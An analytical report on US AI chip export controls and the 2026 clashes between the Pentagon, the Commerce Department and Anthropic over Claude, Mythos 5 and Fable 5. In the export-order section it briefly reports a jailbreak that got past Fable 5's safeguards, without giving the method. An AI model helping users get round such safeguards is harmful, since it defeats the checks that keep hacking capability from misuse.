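The Pentagon barely appears in accounts of how the chip export controls came about, despite their military purpose. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a negotiation mainly between the White House, which wanted to restrict more items, and Commerce, which wanted a narrower list. Several former officials told WIRED that Tarun Chhabra's skill and determination had been central. Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now runs national security policy at Anthropic, according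 to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

The Defense Department did have its usual powers to review licence applications and sit on the committee that controls the Entity List. The October rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on that list.

BIS also had a personal link to defence procurement through its head, Alan Estevez, who had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon and had been the second most senior official in its acquisition office. Few people can have known both sides better, but his knowledge would leave with him, and it did not oblige the buying offices to do anything. The reasons BIS published concerned what China's forces could do with the chips. BIS did not cite which chips American forces were buying or planned to buy.

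### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

Nvidia soon began selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections that kept them within the 2022 limits. BIS revised the rule in October 2023 to cover these chips, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created what Kharon describes as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits on chips, countries under American arms embargoes would have received almost none, and most of the world would have had quotas. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that countries and companies that accepted security conditions would have gained access to the best American models and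 large groups of chips.

The rule was also the first to control model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), this control applied to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers had not published the weights. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. BIS did not control published weights, since anyone could already download them.

This part of the rule tried to control something that spreads as easily as the photograph software, before any known theft. But training computation was a poor guide to military value. A model below the threshold would have needed no licence under this part of the rule, even if the Pentagon had a contract for it and every American brigade relied on it.

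Exporters never had to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Kharon reports that BIS called the requirements "burdensome". American companies and allied governments had also objected to the rule. Nobody seems to have argued that rescinding it would help or harm the armed forces.

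BIS promised a replacement but did not send a draft for White House review until February 2026, and it withdrew that draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the old rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the old rule's planned withdrawal counted as a "rule", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

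The muddle left some exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as they had since November 2023. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used a gap in the rules to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences, though officials disputed that any gap had existed.

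### The H20 and H200 decisions

US policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China reversed twice in four months. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for these sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

The administration then agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent tariff. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely persuaded President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for national security. On this view, the sales would keep China dependent on American technology and give it less reason to develop its own.

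The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The bureau would now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. An exporter had to show, among other things, that an independent American laboratory would test the chips and that the Chinese customer would screen anyone using them remotely. The customer also could not be military, a condition that is weaker than it looks given what resellers did before 2022.

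Defense can still object to individual licences, but reviewers who think the whole policy is mistaken have to contest it one application at a time. Caputo and Curi do not describe any Pentagon role in the decision to allow the sales.

Other controls changed with trade diplomacy. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed foreign organisations. On 30 October the United States and China reached what TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a "freeze-for-freeze" agreement, and BIS suspended the affiliates rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

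### Priority for American buyers

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first access to controlled chips before the government could authorise sales to China. TBPN Digest reports that it would also have exempted trusted American companies from licences for data centres in the Middle East, and that Nvidia opposed it. The Senate attached the proposal to its annual defence authorisation bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December 2025.

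A version of the idea returned a month later in the H200 rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. These conditions are weaker than a right of first refusal because American buyers cannot claim priority and BIS relies largely on the exporter's own figures.

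This rule came closer than any other chip rule to connecting exports with purchases. But it protects buyers in general, without singling out the armed forces or requiring that they be consulted about their needs. It covers orders "for end use in the United States", so as worded it would not benefit an American base in Germany.

The Pentagon has another way to get chips first, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which BIS administers. Under this system, a supplier must fill certain defence orders ahead of commercial ones. BIS therefore already has staff who handle defence buyers' needs and staff who license exports. But the system affects the order in which a factory serves its customers, and gives the defence buyer no say over whether a foreign customer gets the same chip.

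### The scandal and the rule of November 2026

By spring 2026 senior officials were worried about Megaspeed, which buys Nvidia chips and which they suspected of diverting some to China. In May a highly classified memo warned Trump and others about Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed employee whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Jensen Huang disputes that suspicion, according to "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony" (PBS News, December 2026).

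Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six senior sources, describe a long argument inside the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joined Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others in pressing Commerce to act, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his export control chief resisted. Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November, after Lutnick warned in the Oval Office that it would start a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims. Former Commerce employees have separately alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

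The affair became public in November, and Huang resigned, though Nvidia reinstated him later that month. BIS released an interim rule days after he resigned, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule's main provisions.

| Subject | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Data centres anywhere in the world | Requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries |
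| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Requires a licence for advanced chips, except for qualifying customers with American headquarters |
| Chip factories | Makes it harder for a factory to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Formally removes most of it, including the control on model weights |

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chip speed. Since the H200 rule covers chips below 21,000 units each, a data centre could give Chinese customers access to more than 570 such chips before reaching the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings. Centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

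The scandal sped up a rule that was already expected. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), described it as "long-awaited", and Trump had approved action against diversion six months earlier. Officials had known of the problem and disagreed about it, and the publicity made further delay harder.

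The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) makes the unusual admission that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It does not mention the Pentagon. Hegseth's support in the Oval Office mattered, but he was one participant in a dispute that the President settled, and nothing in the reporting suggests that he was raising a concern from his department's buyers.

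Removing the AI Diffusion Rule also ended the only general export control on model weights, although a separate order on AI models was part of the government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

### What the controls have done to China

The evidence on smuggling is worrying but imprecise. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. "Some" could mean anything from a few crates to enough for a large data centre. In December, Jensen Huang told senators that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that his company had complied with the controls, according to PBS News (December 2026) and Newsweek (December 2026), in "Jensen Huang hearing". House Democrats are seeking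 records of the government's investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Shipments are a poor guide to China's computing capacity. Some of that capacity came from legal sales. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. Some is in rented data centres outside China, which a count of chips inside the country would miss. The November 2026 rule suggests that American officials considered the rented share large enough to undermine the rest of the controls.

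China's effort to replace American chips with its own began before the October 2022 controls. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* traces much of the shift to 2018, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE. One senior American official said that on a scale of one to ten, China's determination was "already an eleven" before October 2022. The controls may have given Chinese chip companies more customers at home, because buyers who could not get Nvidia's best chips had to look elsewhere.

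The controls also made the replacements harder to produce. According to CSIS, the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia in design quality before the controls, and they then lost access to advanced American technology. Allies also agreed to the equipment restrictions. An interviewee in War on the Rocks calls that agreement a political success because governments imposed joint controls in peacetime and outside the usual international groups.

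Chinese chips have nevertheless become good enough to concern Washington. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking American export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. On this evidence, the controls probably slowed China without stopping it, but it is unclear by how much, since nobody can observe what China would have built with free access to Nvidia's chips and without four years of American pressure.

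### Whether lost sales weaken the military's suppliers

Opponents of the controls argue that they could hurt the American armed forces, because the Pentagon's commercial suppliers fund development from worldwide sales. If China buys from Huawei instead of Nvidia, Nvidia has less to spend on its next chip and Huawei has more. Nelson similarly argued that technology companies need open markets. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, also doubted the policy, and late in the administration called holding China back "a fool's errand".

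The argument is reasonable in principle and would be strong for a company with idle factories. It is weaker when chips are scarce, because a sale to China then mostly takes a chip from a waiting American customer and adds little to the seller's income. The H200 rule reflects this by requiring exporters to certify that American orders will not suffer. Its opponents would also need to show that lost Chinese revenue had reduced research or supply for the armed forces, but the case that Caputo and Curi attribute to Huang rests on China's dependence instead.

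The 25 per cent tariff on H200 sales gives the US government a financial reason to approve more of them, much as Israel's defence ministry once relied on foreign customers to support its arms industry. Pentagon buyers could in theory counter that incentive by explaining which exports would help an opponent most and which suppliers really needed the income, but none of the chip rules gives them that job.

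### Early control without coordination

The 2022 rule restricted a technology because of what officials expected it to do for China's armed forces, before any known disaster involving AI. The claim that governments act only after a crisis is therefore too strong. The evidence better supports the claim that buying and controlling offices rarely coordinate. Defense took part through licence reviews, the Entity List committee and, in 2026, Hegseth's lobbying, but these connected only the Pentagon's leaders and reviewers with Commerce. In 2022 there was no link to the people who buy AI and chips for the armed forces, and neither the Diffusion Rule nor the November 2026 rule added one.

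The omission did little harm in 2022, because applying a rule about chips for China required little information from American contracting officers. It matters more for rented computing power. Suppose a company runs AI services for the Pentagon in Virginia and rents chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies. Under the November rule, as Morrison Foerster describe it, the company may need an export licence for the chips in Malaysia. The Pentagon office that holds the Virginia contract could threaten to take its business elsewhere, which might persuade the company faster than a licensing dispute would. But the rule does not require anyone to tell that office about the Chinese customers.

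## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models

In 2026 two American departments restricted Anthropic's AI models for different reasons. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not accept the Pentagon's contract terms. The Commerce Department later stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models because officials feared that hackers could misuse them. Anthropic's main product, Claude, is a general-purpose model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with other programs. Ordinary customers use it over the internet and never receive the model weights.

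### The contract and its two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its models were the first on the military's classified networks, according to Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

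Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to block a forbidden use.

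In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

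The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting the rules. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, later defended this position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he points to the uncertainty for military operations when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses. His argument would be strongest if the supplier could switch the system off during an operation, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

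The two sides were arguing about what the Pentagon could do with Claude. As far as is publicly known, they did not discuss who else might obtain the models in the negotiations.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the models unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats rested on conflicting premises, that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and that they could not do without it.

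Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a finding that can bar a supplier from defence contracts. He also forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

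The formal determination followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two procurement laws: section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

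The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had also conducted the negotiations. The Pentagon had not recorded any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. The memo relied largely on the claim that the company had backdoor access to its models inside military systems. The government later retreated from that argument and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It then argued that it did not trust the company. Immediately after the designation, however, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company that "we are very close here".

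This sequence suggests that the Pentagon used the designation as leverage in a contract dispute. Even the appeals court that later ruled for the Pentagon traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The 1988 ban on Toshiba punished an export violation, and the 2023 spyware order was meant to influence whom vendors sold to. The Pentagon did not accuse Anthropic of violating export rules or selling to the wrong customers.

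### Removing Claude from military systems

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline at 2 September. Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court to suspend the designation, but the court refused on 8 April. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

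Contractors had to work out how much of their own software the measures covered. Under Hegseth's February announcement, a company that used Claude only to answer customers' questions could not have kept its defence work. The formal determination was narrower and covered the use of Claude in the Pentagon's information systems by the department or its contractors. The Air Force told contractors by letter to remove Anthropic products and then reversed the instruction, so those that complied at once may have done unnecessary work.

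In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military, too, was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from essential systems, despite using OpenAI's models more widely. They said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. The Army had faced a similar problem with ITT's night-vision equipment, but kept buying from the company despite its criminal conviction. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon accepted the disruption of replacing a supplier because of a dispute over a contract term.

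### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Techdirt recounts that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix software flaws. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

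Anthropic was now controlling the spread of its own technology before any known harm, though no licensing rule required it to. It could choose who used the model and withdraw access later because it kept the weights. But a commercial company was deciding alone how long to hold back a valuable product.

Other officials wanted the model despite the designation. According to the California court's judgment, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. Those discussions are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, although a government can reasonably distrust a supplier and still want to know what its best model can do.

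On 9 June Anthropic released two successors. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations, while Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, was open to everyone. When Fable 5 flagged a request as possibly dangerous, a less capable model answered instead. The next dispute was about these safeguards.

### The export order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the requirement an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them.

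The order did not prohibit American citizens from using the models. But Anthropic could not easily separate American users from foreign ones among its many customers, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Before the release, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of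 hacking tasks.

Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards were perfect, and suspected that no developer could yet make perfect ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set by law, but said this order did not meet that standard. A senior official, speaking anonymously, blamed the company's response to the government's concerns, claiming that its handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

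### Whether online access is an export

Export law developed around goods that cross borders and files that people copy. The June letter applied it to a service that answers users' questions while the model stays on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether the law covers such a service.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter cited two legal provisions, and neither fitted the case well. The first covers military-intelligence uses by users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and identified no such use of the models. The second is the power to impose interim controls under section 1758, the emerging-technology provision that BIS had declined to use for chipmaking equipment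 in 2022.

The letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. Under the rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code there counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule makes sense for a foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights, because that employee has access to the model itself.

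For an ordinary user, the argument is much weaker. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so a brief look or the mere possibility of access does not count. A person who asks Fable 5 to draft a letter sees neither its weights nor its source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Commerce's best reply would be that access could amount to a slow release if distillation can reproduce much of a model. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories copy capabilities this way. Harvard Law Review doubts Commerce's argument because the rules do not treat giving a finished software program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

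The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that, alternatively, a model's individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That argument would apply to a model that explained how to build a missile component, but Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not name any such item. The January 2025 control on model weights would have given Commerce a clearer category, but the government had already stopped enforcing it. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order, arguing among other things that the law protects the free flow of information.

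The international rules offer little more help. According to SIPRI's 2026 analysis, governments can control an AI model as software or as technology. Software that a control list doesn't name is usually controlled only if it is "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach its specified performance. Both tests depend on the model's link to another item, such as a missile or a radar.

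A narrow military model can meet these tests, especially if an arms maker has collected and labelled the training data for one system. If the photograph company retrained its software to guide a particular weapon, the data and the contract would help show the new version's purpose. A general-purpose model like Fable 5 has no such link to a particular weapon. SIPRI notes that off-the-shelf models may still end up in sensitive military systems, but warns that controlling all widely useful models would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. Controls on unlisted items do not solve this problem, because they mainly cover weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo.

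SIPRI recommends that governments specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in lethal autonomous warfare. If the US government adopted SIPRI's suggestion, it could restrict exports of AI for autonomous weapons while the Pentagon insists that its own suppliers allow that use whenever it is lawful. A state may reasonably deny others a weapon it wants for itself, but its procurement and non-proliferation offices would at least need to define that use the same way.

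A company-specific letter only has to name the product, so it avoids the problem of defining a general-purpose model in a control list. It is also easy to enforce against a model that runs on the seller's servers. SIPRI warns that licensing officers can rarely see transfers of software and data, but Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 worldwide within hours of receiving the letter.

### Who decided, and who was consulted

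The public record shows that Lutnick signed the letter and that Commerce did not put it through an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there was no review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that "is-informed" letters do not need formal agreement from State, Defense and Energy, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing the models.

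Commerce therefore bypassed the Defense Department's usual role in licence review. The department could have contested a licence for one foreign customer, but it had no equivalent right to contest a letter that removed the models from every customer. Commerce also relied on section 1758, under which the Defense Department helps choose which technologies to control. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of an interagency review, unless the departments had already identified such models.

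Accounts of what prompted the letter rely mostly on unnamed officials. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), describes efforts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Two administration officials and a senior White House official told Politico that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the safeguards on 11 June. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that the company, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request from the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and chief of staff Susie Wiles met with other senior officials on the morning of 12 June.

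Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. These accounts are compatible, since a call from Amazon could have led officials to examine a risk they then judged for themselves. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's description of the jailbreak. Someone at the Pentagon may also have given an informal opinion, though the formal procedure did not require one.

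Members of Congress from both parties criticised the department's methods. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

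Policy analysts made similar complaints. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, described the order as a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) called for intermediate options. The government's own users also lost access, which such options might have prevented.

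### The NSA's loss of access

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is part of the Defense Department. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 because of the restrictions, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 24 June 2026). The New York Times reported that the NSA had been using the model to find weaknesses in software, according to a summary by the Russian state outlet RT in Baton Rouge Post (*US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*).

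The most likely cause is that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with the order. The supply-chain designation may also have contributed, since it was still in force and Nextgov's headline for DiMolfetta's article linked the loss to that dispute. Either way, part of the Pentagon was using a new Anthropic model three months after Hegseth declared the company's products a risk. The removal deadline was still more than two months away, so this use did not necessarily break the March order. But it suggests that at least some NSA officials thought the model was useful enough to outweigh their concerns about Anthropic.

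If the export order was the cause, a measure meant to keep a hacking tool from foreigners also took it from an American agency that was looking for the same kinds of flaws. Fuller consultation could have revealed this effect before Commerce acted. The department might then have delayed the order for government users, authorised them in advance, or accepted the loss if the danger seemed great enough.

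By 30 June Commerce had made exceptions for releases to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. On the same day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, although the sentence quoted from Lutnick's letter covers all exports of both models. The controls had lasted 18 days, and on 1 July *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to restore access.

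### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

The end of the export order did not affect the supply-chain designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and that his designation under section 3252 had no adequate basis. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. She rejected only the claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers and some claims against agencies that had taken little or no action.

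On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this language targets hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, interpreting "manipulate" and "deny" broadly, without requiring bad intent. It also deferred to the Pentagon's judgement about national security.

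Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the act as aimed at subversion by deception, and warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. Her warning matters for controlling the spread of AI because contracts are one of the few ways a seller can limit what a buyer does with its product. If the photograph company refused to let the Army share its software with an allied force, the Army might argue that the refusal was also a supply-chain risk.

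| Measure | Who decided | Legal basis | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies to stop using Anthropic, 27 February | President Trump | Presidential instruction | Unlawful retaliation, according to the California court |
| Contractors to cut all ties, 27 February | Hegseth | Claimed power over supply-chain risks | Beyond his authority, according to the California court |
| First designation, 3 March | Hegseth | Section 3252 | Unlawful, according to the California court |
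| Second designation, 3 March | Hegseth | Supply chain act of 2018 | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |
| Licence for foreign users, 12 June | Lutnick | Export rules and section 1758 | Withdrawn on 30 June |

The two rulings concern different statutes, but they also conflict on whether there was a constitutional violation. The D.C. Circuit found none. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the California ruling removes the broader ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

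On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic's case was still open in mid-November.

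### Michael's threat to other laboratories

In October Michael vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

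Michael had no power to impose such controls, but he sat on the President's AI task force, which gave him some influence beyond the Pentagon. Companies had reason to take the threat seriously after the June order, when one letter from Commerce shut down two models worldwide in an evening.

Kessler had made a milder version of the same point in July. An executive order in June had told agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system, although the government had not published the framework or said which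 models it covered.

Kessler's warning at least concerned the spread of potentially dangerous models. Michael's threat was broader, because "cooperation" could also include accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. He did not say it would, but he had negotiated those terms with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the company's designation.

### Coordination, collision or leverage

The June order looks more like a collision between departments than coordination, because Commerce used a procedure that did not require it to consider what the Pentagon knew or needed. The NSA seems to have lost access as a result. White House officials brought several departments together at short notice to deal with one product, but left no public rule for consulting military users next time.

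The evidence suggests that the June order was not punishment for Anthropic's refusal in February. No public document shows the Pentagon asking Commerce for the order, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days, while the contract dispute remained unresolved. If officials had wanted to force Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, they gave up their strongest pressure before it did. The two disputes did involve the same administration and company, and the anonymous official's complaint about lost trust resembles the Pentagon's argument in court. Evidence that Hegseth or Michael asked Lutnick for the order before 12 June would change this judgement.

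The February designation and the October threat are better described as leverage. In February the Pentagon used a procurement power to win a contract dispute, and in October one of its officials threatened to use another department's export power against uncooperative companies. If Commerce began to impose licence requirements at the Pentagon's request, procurement officials would finally influence export control. But they would be rewarding suppliers for obedience, which may have little to do with how dangerous those suppliers' models would be in foreign hands.

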